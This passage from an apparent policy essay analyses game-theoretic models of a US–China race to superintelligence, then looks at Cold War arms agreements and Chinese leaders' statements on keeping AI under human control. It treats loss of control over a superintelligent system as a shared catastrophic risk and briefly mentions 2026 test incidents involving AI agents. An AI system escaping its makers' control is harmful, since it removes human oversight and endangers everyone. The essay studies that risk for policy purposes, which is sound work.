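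When C is 1, a state does better to race whatever its rival does, although both would prefer a mutual pause. When C is 3, a state does better to pause if its rival pauses, but being the only one to pause is still the worst result. When C is 10, a state does slightly better to pause even if its rival is racing. At parity, an agreement to pause becomes possible when C passes 1.59 and unnecessary when C passes 8.86.

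### What a capability gap does

Now suppose that one state leads by 0.2. Racing adds 0.15 on the same scale, so if only the trailing state races, it can close most of the gap.

| | At parity | Leader, gap of 0.2 | Laggard, gap of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning if both pause | 50% | 88% | 12% |
| Chance of winning if it races alone | 82% | 97% | 38% |
| Lowest C at which it pauses if its rival pauses | 1.59 | −0.38 | 3.56 |
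| Lowest C at which it pauses even if its rival races | 8.86 | 1.35 | 16.38 |

The leader will join a mutual pause at almost any level of fear of catastrophe, because it would probably win anyway. Its first threshold is negative, so it would match a pause by the laggard even if its officials thought a catastrophe somewhat better than losing to the rival. The laggard is much harder to persuade, because racing more than triples its chance of winning and adds danger only in the cases where it wins.

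If both states have the same C, they both race when C is below 1.35. Between 1.35 and 3.56, the leader pauses and the laggard races. Above 3.56 they both pause, and this is the only stable outcome even for values of C far above those at issue here. The laggard need not worry about being tricked, since the leader is frightened enough to pause whatever the laggard does. With these numbers, the Trust outcome disappears once the capability gap exceeds about 0.13. A capability gap therefore eases the problem of trust, but the laggard must fear catastrophe more before it will pause.

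As the gap grows, the laggard's first threshold rises toward a limit of 4.18, so a mutual pause is stable at any gap if C is above that level. Near parity, a mutual race is also stable, so the two governments could still end up racing.

Subversion is less likely to end in catastrophe than a race between both sides. If the laggard races alone from 0.2 behind, it wins 38 percent of the time and loses control in 15 percent of those wins, so the overall chance of catastrophe is about 6 percent, compared with 15 percent if both race. From 0.4 behind, the chance is about 1 percent. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of risky technology races, gives a more hopeful result for weak laggards. If the laggard is not very capable, or the rivals are only moderately hostile, it does not use the risky technology unless it catches up.

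The thresholds are sensitive to the other assumptions. Reducing W from 1 to 0.7 lowers the threshold for a mutual pause at parity from 1.59 to 0.81. Doubling σ lowers it to 0.76. One state always wins in these formulas, so σ measures how much the outcome depends on luck, rather than uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible at all, as Roussel and colleagues interpret it. The formulas therefore don't show that such uncertainty encourages restraint, though it might well do so.

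The probability of catastrophe matters even more. The model uses the same quantity, 1 − s, for the risk of racing and for the speed that racing adds. An official might agree that racing would give the United States this much extra speed but put the risk at 5 percent instead of 15. The threshold at parity would then be 6.77, and at a risk of 1 percent it would be nearly 38.

### When the two governments fear different amounts

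Roussel and colleagues give both states the same C and leave separate beliefs for later work. This assumes that the harm would be equal and that both governments would judge it to be the same. Since each condition concerns one state's own choice, it is easy to give each state its own C, at least if each knows the other's.

With the gap still at 0.2, if C is 5 for the leader and 1 for the laggard, the leader pauses and the laggard races. If the two values are swapped, each state is willing to pause if the other does, so they are in a trust dilemma and could settle on either a mutual pause or a mutual race. The total amount of fear is the same in both cases, but a mutual pause is possible only in the second, where the laggard is more afraid. If the leader's C then rises from 1 to 2, the leader will pause whatever the laggard does, and the laggard will follow.

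So equal harm is not strictly necessary. A leader that expected to suffer less than the laggard might still join a pause, so it should help if Beijing fears the political effects of an AI disaster more than Washington does. An accident that fell mainly on the leader, perhaps because its economy relies more on AI, would be more troubling, because the laggard would then have the lower C and the model requires it to have the higher one.

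Governments also have to guess how frightened their rivals are. In a trust dilemma, a state should pause if it is confident enough that the other side will. At parity, with the numbers used above, it needs to be 79 percent confident if C is 2, 48 percent if C is 3, and 13 percent if C is 6. The more a government fears losing control, the less it needs to trust its rival. But this doesn't help a government that keeps its fear private if its rival thinks it is indifferent.

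### What a pause would leave in place

In this model, the leader's willingness to pause depends on the assumption that a mutual pause does not end the contest. Both states take full precautions, and one of them eventually wins safely. At a gap of 0.2 and a W of 1, the mutual pause is worth 0.88 to the leader and only 0.12 to the laggard. By pausing, the laggard accepts a safer contest that it will probably lose, which is a long-standing objection to unequal arms control.

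A treaty that stopped development indefinitely would have a different effect. Suppose we change the model so that a mutual pause freezes the contest for good and each state values that outcome at 0.5. At a gap of 0.2, the laggard would agree even if its C were zero, since racing alone would be worth only 0.32 to it. The leader would need a C of at least 2.23, because it would be giving up a contest it expected to win. Which state is harder to persuade therefore depends on whether the pause preserves the lead.

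A leader that wanted to keep its position could offer the laggard something in return for staying behind. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, analyze a pact in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries. The pact needs no outside enforcer if each side gains more from keeping it than from breaking it. When the rewards of being ahead are high, though, such a pact can prevent a race only if the gap between the two sides is neither too small nor too large. In the earlier model, sharing discoveries reduces W because it makes defeat less bad. Reducing W from 1 to 0.7 would lower the laggard's threshold from 3.56 to 2.19, which is still a substantial level of fear.

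### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

People who think a race is unavoidable often describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would prefer joint restraint to a race. A promise to pause is then worth little, because each side would want to break it even if it were sure the other would comply. In a trust dilemma, a state that is confident of its rival's restraint does not want to race, so reassurance can be enough to prevent one.

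Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, and they start from premises that supporters of racing accept. Supporters usually argue that superintelligence is worth racing for because it would give its owner a decisive military advantage, even over a nuclear power. Katzke and Futerman reply that a state would have reason to attack first if a rival were about to gain such an advantage. A system powerful enough to defeat a superpower would also endanger its makers if they lost control of it. Its abilities would have to grow very fast to produce a decisive advantage before others could respond, and control is hardest when abilities grow that fast. If the project succeeded, the few people in charge would have immense power over their own country, which Katzke and Futerman consider a threat to American democracy.

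Katzke and Futerman illustrate the dilemma with a payoff of 10 to each state if both cooperate and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. (Their table works only if the column player's number comes first.) With these payoffs, a state should cooperate if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will. They conclude that verification, each state's means of checking on the other, could support an agreement even if it were far from perfect.

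The argument is weakest in assuming a low payoff for racing alone. Katzke and Futerman assume that states care most about survival and do not seek dominance for its own sake. Such a state would gain little by racing against a rival that has stopped. But the policymakers who talk of winning the AI race often also want wealth and influence over other countries. If they value these enough, the payoff for racing alone exceeds the payoff for cooperation, and the trust dilemma becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

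Katzke and Futerman also describe a case in which a state would race even though it cares only about survival. The United States is close to building superintelligence and estimates a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it estimates a 20 percent chance that China will go ahead, leading to either loss of control or Chinese military dominance. The United States considers these outcomes equally bad, so it builds. That conclusion depends heavily on equating domination with extinction. If the 20 percent risk were entirely of Chinese dominance, the United States would do better to hold back once it judged loss of control more than twice as bad as dominance.

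Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organization, treat the choice between the two dilemmas as a matter of degree. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, study a race to AI that can replace human thinking on most important tasks. The first state to build it gets A and the other gets B. If either accelerates by neglecting safety, both pay a cost c. A careful state has a probability x, below one half, of beating a rival that accelerates. The race is a prisoner's dilemma when

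(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

and otherwise a coordination game, which here has the same structure as a trust dilemma. The left side is the expected gain from accelerating against a careful rival. If x were 0.18, as in the example above, the shared cost would have to exceed about a third of the difference between finishing first and second.

In the RAND model, however, no amount of fear can make a state hold back while its rival accelerates. Both states then suffer the full harm whatever the first state does, and holding back only reduces its chance of finishing first. A mutual race is therefore always stable. Roussel and colleagues get a different result because a careful state in their model may still win, and its victory would be safe. That is plausible if the first superintelligence ends the race, but less so if the loser can keep building and cause a catastrophe later. In that case, even two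 very frightened governments would need an agreement to hold back.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) also reject the prisoner's dilemma. They argue that supporters of racing may overestimate what the winner would gain, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. The second point is important in a trust dilemma because a state that accelerates as a precaution gives its rival a reason to do the same.

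Some of the people running the race describe preferences that fit a trust dilemma. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would join. He answered, "I think so" (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026, *Racing to Ruin*). Anthropic's Dario Amodei agreed but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. Their remarks are weak evidence about governments, and a company risks little by favoring a pause that it does not expect.

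A laboratory experiment suggests that people may keep racing for reasons that payoff tables leave out. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe development and unsafe development, which was faster and paid more. The maximum risk from unsafe development was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. The researchers concluded that early momentum, the opponent's behavior and fear of falling behind could all drive unsafe choices, as well as a participant's taste for risk. But each player bore only their own risk, so the experiment did not test whether a danger to both players would make them more careful.

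### How much rivals should know about each other

If close races are more dangerous, telling rivals how close they are could do harm. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) reexamine this finding with a more realistic contest in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the highest score always wins, but Emery-Xu and colleagues allow for luck. They use "decisiveness", the inverse of σ, for how reliably a small lead turns into victory.

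Public knowledge of capabilities has two effects. Rivals who discover that they are far apart in capability compete less, while those who discover that they are close cut back on safety. The second effect outweighs the first only when decisiveness is high, above about 6 in the plotted example. Below that level, it is safer for the two states to know each other's capabilities than for each to know only its own. The model shares Roussel and colleagues' assumption that a disaster would affect all states equally.

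Historical cases suggest that information about a rival's progress can either slow a race or speed it up. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union had hundreds of long-range missiles and was far ahead, so the United States hurried to catch up. By 1961, when the United States learned the truth, it had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Better information might have slowed that race. The launch of Sputnik in 1957 had the opposite effect, because it showed Washington that a close rival had reached orbit first. President Eisenhower, who had not been treating speed as a priority, began to do so.

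The early work on nuclear weapons suggests that restraint may be easier while it is still unclear whether a technology will work. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results. As the estimates narrowed, the United States greatly increased its spending and continued despite Edward Teller's fear that a test might ignite the atmosphere. Similarly, governments may find it hardest to slow down when they become confident that superintelligence is within reach.

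Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider the case where the loser's carelessness can cause a disaster too, perhaps through its own risky tests. Each state then bears the full competitive disadvantage of its own caution but controls only part of the risk. If the two contribute equally to overall safety, enmity is at its maximum and neither knows its own capability, they choose half as much safety as they would if only the winner's precautions counted. A danger that either state could cause may give both a reason to want an agreement, but without one it can make each less careful.

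### Races with more than one round

In all the calculations so far, each state makes a single choice. Real governments can watch, respond and change course, which might help them cooperate. In many repeated games, players who care enough about the future cooperate because they expect retaliation if they cheat. Abraham and colleagues point out that the race they study would end when someone succeeded, after which no one could retaliate. They therefore model a series of rounds, any of which might be the last.

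Cooperation then depends partly on what the states gain while they wait. If the breakthrough is probably far off, the threat of a permanent race can sustain restraint, provided that two careful states gain more in the meantime than two reckless ones. As the breakthrough approaches, future gains matter less and the temptation to accelerate grows, which is a reason to negotiate early. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND study, adds dangers that build up over time and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation.

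*Racing to Ruin* concerns two firms, though Fudenberg and Koh think the analysis may also apply to the United States and China. Each firm advances until it stops for good, and stopping removes any further risk from its own development. If each firm can immediately see the other stop, neither goes beyond a point at which it would choose to stop even if its rival stood still. If the firms learn of each other's stops too slowly, both may race forever, which makes disaster certain, because a firm that stopped would fall behind for too long before its rival noticed and stopped as well.

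Trust matters separately from the speed of detection. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm may suspect that the other will never stop. In a setting where both would stop immediately if they trusted each other, too much suspicion makes disaster certain. At moderate levels of trust, faster detection can make things worse for a while, because each firm is tempted to wait until it sees the other stop. Similarly, a government might agree that a mutual pause is best but still refuse to pause first.

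In a second paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let firms slow down, pause and restart while safety research advances at a steady rate. Danger arises when the more capable firm gets ahead of what safety research can handle. Unlike in the first paper, the danger continues during a pause until safety research catches up. If the danger is low, the firms race. If it is moderate, they may race or pace themselves, and if it is high enough, racing is no longer stable. Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain because firms have less time to wait. Hidden progress makes pacing harder to sustain because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

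When the firms set their own pace, the follower keeps racing. The leader advances a certain distance beyond what is safe, then pauses until either safety research or its rival catches up. It can let the follower come closer because only the most advanced system creates the danger. So a pause may preserve none of the leader's advantage, and the shared danger may produce the parity that people had hoped it would make unnecessary.

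The leader in Fudenberg and Koh's model gives up some profit by waiting, but it does not risk being conquered. A government that expected superintelligence to bring a decisive military advantage would give up much more by waiting. It would wait only if it feared its own next system more than a rival that had caught up.

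## Earlier agreements between unequal rivals facing a common hazard

The Cold War offers the best evidence on how governments behave when they are unequal rivals facing a common hazard. Between 1963 and 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union made four agreements about dangers that threatened both, and none set equal ceilings. In the 1980s scientists warned of another such danger, nuclear winter, and no agreement followed. These cases are few and mostly involve the same two governments, but they differ enough to suggest when a common hazard can substitute for parity.

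### Fallout and the test ban

A nuclear explosion in the open air scatters radioactive dust, or fallout, which the wind carries across borders. In 1954 an American test in the Pacific, code-named Bravo, released the energy of 15 million tons of TNT, though its designers had expected eight million. Burr and Montford (2003) describe the consequences in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*. Fallout reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, and contributed to one man's death. A military analysis found that a bomb of this size contaminated about 5,000 square miles heavily enough to endanger human life. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American weapons program, denied that testing damaged health, while its own studies raised questions about strontium-90, a radioactive substance that was getting into food. In 2001 American government researchers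 tentatively concluded that fallout from the tests of the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States.

Fallout harmed people whichever country had set off the bomb, and the United States and the Soviet Union were far from equal in strength. The American figures below come from the Department of Energy's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024). The Soviet figures are estimates by Robert Norris and Hans Kristensen, which the Indian disarmament group CNDP reprinted in *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*.

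| | US warheads | Soviet warheads | US warheads per Soviet warhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 | 28,133 | 4,238 | 6.6 |
| 1968 | 29,561 | 9,399 | 3.1 |
| 1972 | 26,516 | 14,478 | 1.8 |
| 1978 | 24,418 | 25,393 | 0.96 |

In 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing and began to negotiate a ban on all tests. They got stuck on underground explosions. Experts had concluded that a network of 170 monitoring posts could detect explosions in the air down to one kiloton, and 90 percent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. But a small underground explosion can look like an earthquake to distant instruments, so the United States insisted on visiting suspicious sites. It first asked for about 20 visits a year, then came down to between eight and ten, and President Kennedy was willing to consider five. The Soviet Union usually offered three, and for a time offered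 none.

The inequality between the two sides had not prevented them from wanting a ban, but it made the Soviets unwilling to admit inspectors. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, wrote in his memoirs that if inspectors had come, "they would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position." American demands for inspections rested partly on a mistake. Air Force analysts had greatly overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes, and therefore the number of visits needed, but their work was so secret that it took years for anyone to find the error.

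The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, and the United States followed two weeks later. Together they tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962. On July 2, 1963, Khrushchev offered to ban tests in the air, in space and under water, saying this would avoid the question of inspections, according to the Arms Control Association. After agreeing to leave out underground tests, negotiators in Moscow needed only 12 days to finish, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty on August 5. The treaty bans almost exactly the tests that harmed other countries, since it permits an underground explosion only if the radioactive debris stays inside the testing country, according to the Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*.

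Both sides gave something up under the 1963 Nuclear Test Ban Treaty. The Soviet Union had done almost all its testing in the open air, and the US Atomic Energy Commission knew of only one Soviet underground test before the treaty. The United States could no longer test bombs as large as the biggest Soviet ones, one of which had yielded about 58 megatons. Secretary of Defense McNamara testified, however, that it could develop a warhead of 50 to 60 megatons without further tests. The United States also lost the chance to study how nuclear explosions black out radar, because it could not reproduce the effect underground. According to Time's *Defense*, McNamara could only tell senators that designers would work around the remaining uncertainties. Each country relied on its own instruments to check compliance. In his *Special Message to the Senate on the Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, Kennedy (1963)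 said that the treaty banned only those tests "that we ourselves can police".

### Whether the ban simply suited the leader

A skeptic can explain the treaty without giving fallout much of a role. American officials defended it at home as a way to stay ahead. Kennedy told the Senate that the United States had more experience of underground testing than any other nation and intended to use it. McNamara said that confining Soviet tests to a harder and more expensive environment would "prolong the duration of our technological superiority". The journalist I. F. Stone quoted this testimony in The New York Review of Books in 1970 and concluded that the administration had sold the treaty as a success within the arms race. The skeptic can also point out that John McCone, then chairman of the AEC, had pressed for a ban on only atmospheric tests in early 1959 because he wanted underground testing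 to continue. President Eisenhower proposed something close to this that April, and the Soviet Union refused.

But American officials disagreed about who would gain from a test ban, and the answer depended on what they counted, as it did in the later quarrels over SALT I. In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1963), the heads of the armed services, rejected the claim that a ban would preserve American superiority. They were discussing a broader ban than the eventual treaty, and they feared that the Soviet Union would develop new weapons through small underground tests that nobody could detect. In July McCone (1963), by then director of the CIA, argued in a *Draft Memorandum From Director of Central Intelligence McCone to Secretary of Defense* that a ban would preserve the Soviet lead in weapons of 13 to 100 megatons. He thought this would put the United States at a disadvantage in strategic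 weapons, even though he expected the United States to have three or four times as many missiles as the Soviet Union.

The limits of detection are a better explanation for the treaty's partial ban than an American plan to stay ahead. McNamara told the senators that a properly inspected ban on all tests would have preserved the American lead even better. Washington had tried for five years to get one and failed because Moscow would not accept enough inspections.

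The governments also had other motives. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and he worried most about China. Soviet leaders worried about West Germany. Khrushchev had fallen out with Beijing and was struggling to pay for the arms race, and the Cuban missile crisis had brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to war in October 1962. Governments had known about fallout for nine years and had resumed testing in spite of it, so fallout cannot explain why they agreed in 1963, but it does explain why they were under such pressure to agree to something. Eisenhower complained to his advisers in 1954 that "everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers", and he wanted a moratorium partly for that reason.

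The treaty was a success for public health because the three governments that signed it in Moscow stopped testing in the air. More than 100 other countries signed it too. The two main holdouts, France and China, had nuclear programs but no sizeable arsenals, and their people breathed the same air as everyone else. China exploded its first bomb in October 1964 and carried out 22 more atmospheric tests through 1980. Both governments were less concerned about the common hazard than about being permanently behind.

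The ban did not slow the arms race. In return for the Joint Chiefs' support, Kennedy promised vigorous underground testing, well-equipped laboratories, readiness to resume atmospheric tests, and better monitoring of the Soviet Union. The AEC told Stone in April 1970 that the United States had held 210 tests since the treaty. Stone wrote that this was more than twice the number before it, but his figures for the earlier period are much too low. He counts 224 tests by the two superpowers before the treaty, while Burr and Montford count 231 atmospheric tests between 1953 and 1958 (including some British ones) and over 200 tests in 1961 and 1962. Still, 210 tests in less than seven years is about 30 a year. American scientists used the tests to develop warheads for missile defenses and for missiles that carry several warheads each.

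Both governments could accept the 1963 test ban treaty because it did not settle who would be ahead later. McNamara could expect the United States to keep its lead, and Khrushchev could still try to catch up by any means except the tests it banned. By 1972 the Soviet nuclear stockpile had more than tripled, and by 1978 it was larger than the American one.

### The hotline

The Cuban crisis also led to an agreement that required little of either country. In October 1962 messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to arrive, and Moscow broadcast some of its replies on the radio to save time. On June 20, 1963, American and Soviet negotiators in Geneva agreed to set up a direct teleprinter link between the two capitals. The common hazard was a war started by delay or misunderstanding, which would have been as bad for the United States, with 28,000 warheads, as for the Soviet Union, with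 4,000.

The hotline between Washington and Moscow did not require either side to give up weapons, and operators could check it by sending test messages. The two governments first used it in a crisis during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, when American and Soviet fleets were both in the Mediterranean, and they later improved it with satellites. Because a hotline does not limit either side's strength, it does not require parity, but it also does little to slow a race. The AI incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September 2026 is a similar arrangement.

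### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

With the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, the superpowers addressed a danger that came mainly from other countries. Burr and Montford report that in August 1962 the American secretary of state, Dean Rusk, told the Soviet ambassador that the two superpowers disagreed about which countries would be most threatening with nuclear weapons, but that both would be better off if none of those countries had any. The treaty recognizes as nuclear-weapon states the five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. Every other member promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and lets the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that it is not diverting nuclear material from civilian use. In return, the nuclear powers promise to share peaceful nuclear technology and to negotiate in good faith toward nuclear disarmament.

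The United States had three times as many warheads as the Soviet Union in 1968, but this hardly mattered to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which required neither country to give up any. Washington abandoned a plan to run a nuclear fleet jointly with European allies, which Moscow had seen as a route to a West German bomb. Moscow tolerated American nuclear weapons on West German soil, provided that Americans kept control of them. The NPT is therefore good evidence that unequal rivals can cooperate to restrain others, but much weaker evidence that they will restrain themselves.

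The treaty is more surprising as an agreement between countries with nuclear weapons and those without. It is openly unequal, yet nearly every country has joined, and in 1995 the members made it permanent. Many of the weaker states feared the spread of nuclear weapons themselves, because a neighbor might get them first. Ireland, which had no nuclear ambitions, had campaigned for such a treaty since 1958. But shared fear was only part of the explanation. Some countries relied on a superpower's protection, others wanted help with nuclear energy, and the United States pressured allies that seemed tempted to build their own weapons.

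India refused to join a treaty it considered discriminatory, and it tested a nuclear device in 1974. Israel and Pakistan also stayed out. North Korea joined and then announced its withdrawal in 2003. Iraq, a member, ran a secret weapons program that inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War, because until then they had mostly checked the sites and materials that governments declared. Even so, in *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013*, Kristensen and Norris (2013) counted nine countries with nuclear weapons, far fewer than Kennedy had feared.

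### The Biological Weapons Convention

Germs can spread back to the country that released them. When President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, he said they had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and might cause global epidemics. Of the official reasons for these agreements, this is the closest to the current worry about losing control of AI.

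Renunciation also suited the United States. It had tens of thousands of nuclear warheads and did not need a second way to kill whole populations, but biological weapons were cheap and might have given much weaker countries that ability. Nobody could say which superpower was stronger, because both kept their biological programs secret, but the United States had a large program and had carried out extensive trials. Nixon ordered the destruction of the American stocks before there was any treaty. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972, forbids members to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons but allows work on germs for medicine and defense.

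The convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union and the United States both had vetoes. The Soviet government signed and then expanded its program. In the early 1970s it created an organization called Biopreparat, which developed weapons under the cover of civilian biotechnology. The program as a whole came to employ tens of thousands of people, who worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat. A senior Soviet scientist who defected to Britain in 1989 revealed how large the program was, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it had existed.

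The Soviet biological weapons program is the case that most damages the argument from shared danger. Soviet leaders knew that these weapons could harm their own people, and the program continued for another decade after they did so at Sverdlovsk. One reason may be that the risk of a weapon rebounding on its user is a reason not to release it, but not necessarily a reason not to build it. A government that trusts its own laboratories can accept Nixon's warning about uncontrollable consequences and still develop the weapons in secret. Some Soviet officials also seem to have believed that the Americans still had a secret program of their own, and without inspections they had no good way to find out that they were wrong.

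### Nuclear winter

In December 1983 five American scientists published the TTAPS study, named after their initials. They concluded that soot from the fires of a nuclear war would rise into the stratosphere and drastically cool large parts of the Earth for months (Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, 2024). An internal study that year at Lawrence Livermore, a laboratory that designs American warheads, projected that a full-scale war could cut the light reaching the ground in the Northern Hemisphere by 90 percent or more and cool the continents by up to 30°C (Portside, 2024).

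If the scientists who predicted nuclear winter were right, a country that launched a large surprise attack would face darkness, cold and hunger even if its victim had no weapons left. This harm would not depend on retaliation, as the deterrence that McNamara described did, so nuclear winter is the closest historical parallel to shared exposure.

Officials in Washington took the theory of nuclear winter seriously enough to study it. The Defense Nuclear Agency gave briefings on "atmospheric trauma" in 1984, and a 1988 interagency study projected severe disruption of food supplies, according to the National Security Archive (2022). In February 1985 President Reagan referred publicly to scientists' warnings that a nuclear war would "wipe out the Earth as we know it", in a clip from Retro Report's documentary. An outside report to the Pentagon that year raised questions about strategy and the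 choice of targets, but it did not represent official policy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Report Warns Pentagon of Perils of a Nuclear Winter*. The Pentagon told Congress that the findings supported what it was already doing, including research on missile defense.

In 1986 GAO, Congress's auditor, judged nuclear winter plausible but found large uncertainties about how a war would unfold, how cities would burn and how well computers could model the atmosphere, according to a summary of its report *Nuclear Winter*. A copy of the report at the National Security Archive shows that GAO found no consensus that policy had to change. The US stockpile also stayed nearly the same size, with 23,305 warheads in 1983 and 23,205 in 1988.

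Less is known about what Soviet leaders thought of nuclear winter. In December 1984 American intelligence analysts believed that they understood Soviet research on it fairly well, but they wrote that the leaders' private views "are not known" (The Black Vault, *The Soviet Approach to Nuclear Winter*, 1984). Some Americans suspected the Soviet government of using the theory as propaganda, and RAND's *Nuclear winter*, a paper on both countries' strategies, warned that the political atmosphere might obstruct sober discussion of it. The estimated Soviet stockpile grew from about 36,000 warheads in 1983 to 45,000 in 1986.

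The best evidence of influence concerns Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985. The physicist Frank von Hippel told Retro Report that Gorbachev had testified that nuclear winter increased his concern about nuclear war and the arms race. It may well have, but Gorbachev also wanted to cut military spending and improve relations with the West, and the Chernobyl disaster in 1986 showed him the dangers of radiation more directly. The treaty on intermediate-range missiles that he and Reagan signed in 1987 removed only a small part of either arsenal. The American stockpile shrank most rapidly as the Cold War ended, from 21,392 warheads in 1990 to 13,708 in 1992. According to the Johns Hopkins review, interest in nuclear winter then largely died down until scientists began to study a possible war between India and Pakistan.

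A government that wanted to act on the risk of nuclear winter would have had to rely on untestable calculations and scrap most of its warheads to get below a threshold that no one could locate.

### The conditions that recur

The agreements that worked seem to differ from the rest in four ways: people could see the hazard, the agreement covered a narrow activity, compliance was easy to check, and the leader lost little by agreeing. The entries below are judgments, and they treat the NPT as an agreement between the two superpowers.

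| | Visible hazard | Narrow limits | Cheap checking | Little lost by the leader | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test ban | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | The signatories stopped testing in the air |
| Hotline | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Both sides used it |
| NPT | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Fewer nuclear states than expected |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Partly | No | No | Yes | The Soviet Union cheated on a huge scale |
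| Nuclear winter | No | No | No | No | No agreement |

There are too few cases to say how much each condition matters, but the Biological Weapons Convention shows that it is not enough for the leader to have little to give up. It also suggests that verification matters most when the side that is behind could gain from cheating.

AI partly meets the first condition. The test incidents of 2026 were real, and companies published the details. Stone observed that the campaign against nuclear testing succeeded when strontium-90 turned up in babies' milk, whereas predictions of universal destruction had mostly bored people. Nothing AI agents did in 2026 came close to that. A permanent loss of control, like nuclear winter, is known only from theory and forecasts.

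Narrow limits would be harder to find for AI than they were for nuclear testing in 1963. Fallout was a by-product of testing, so governments could avoid it by testing underground and still improve their bombs. With superintelligence, the same ability makes a system both valuable and dangerous. Washington and Beijing could agree to keep AI agents off the open internet during tests, which, like the test ban, would let the race continue. Such a rule might well prevent some accidents, but it would not protect anyone from a system that its makers had deployed on purpose and could no longer control.

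The prospects for checking compliance with an AI agreement look even worse. Instruments thousands of miles away can detect an atmospheric nuclear explosion. Satellites can find a large data center, but they cannot show whether its computers are training a dangerous system or serving ordinary customers. In this respect AI is more like biology, where the same laboratory can make vaccines or weapons.

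How much the leader would lose depends on what the agreement restricts. It would lose very little from a hotline or shared testing standards, but a good deal from a halt to its most advanced work. The two countries could also cooperate to keep the most dangerous systems away from everyone else while both continue their own work. Two very unequal rivals accepted this kind of arrangement in the 1968 NPT while they were still improving their own nuclear weapons.

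## How the Chinese government describes the risk

The argument from shared exposure depends on both governments believing that losing control of AI would harm them. Outsiders have to judge Beijing's beliefs mostly from what officials and people close to them publish. American intelligence analysts had a similar difficulty in 1984, when they thought they understood Soviet research on nuclear winter but did not know what Soviet leaders privately made of it. Xi Jinping's statements carry more weight than a professor's essay, which may show only what is safe to say in public. Xi leads the Communist Party as well as the state, so ministries repeat his phrases in their own documents.

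### Xi on human control

In his keynote speech at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi devoted one of four parts to safety. He urged countries to "ensure that AI is always under human control" and to establish laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response (Xiao, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, 2026). At the White House on September 24, he said that China and the United States had "both the capability and responsibility" to keep AI's development under human control (The Business Times, *'Under human control'*, 2026).

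Xi Jinping raised the subject again when he met Donald Trump in Shenzhen on November 19. He said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, according to Xinhua's official English account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The Chinese version, Yang and Wang's *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026), uses the phrase 始终处于人类控制之下 ("always under human control"), so the English is no stronger than the Chinese.

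Some of the government's terms are less precise than their English translations suggest. The Chinese word for safety, *anquan*, also means security, so "safety risks" can include hacking and hostile propaganda as well as AI that people can't control. "Human control" is less ambiguous, but Xi has not said which decisions it covers for AI in general. He has been specific about nuclear weapons, agreeing with President Biden in November 2024 that people should keep control of decisions to use them.

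It is unclear whether Xi had superintelligence in mind. In the Chinese account, he uses the ordinary Chinese term for artificial intelligence. Trump proposes cooperation on farm goods, energy and "super intelligence" (超级智能), but the White House uses that name for all AI.

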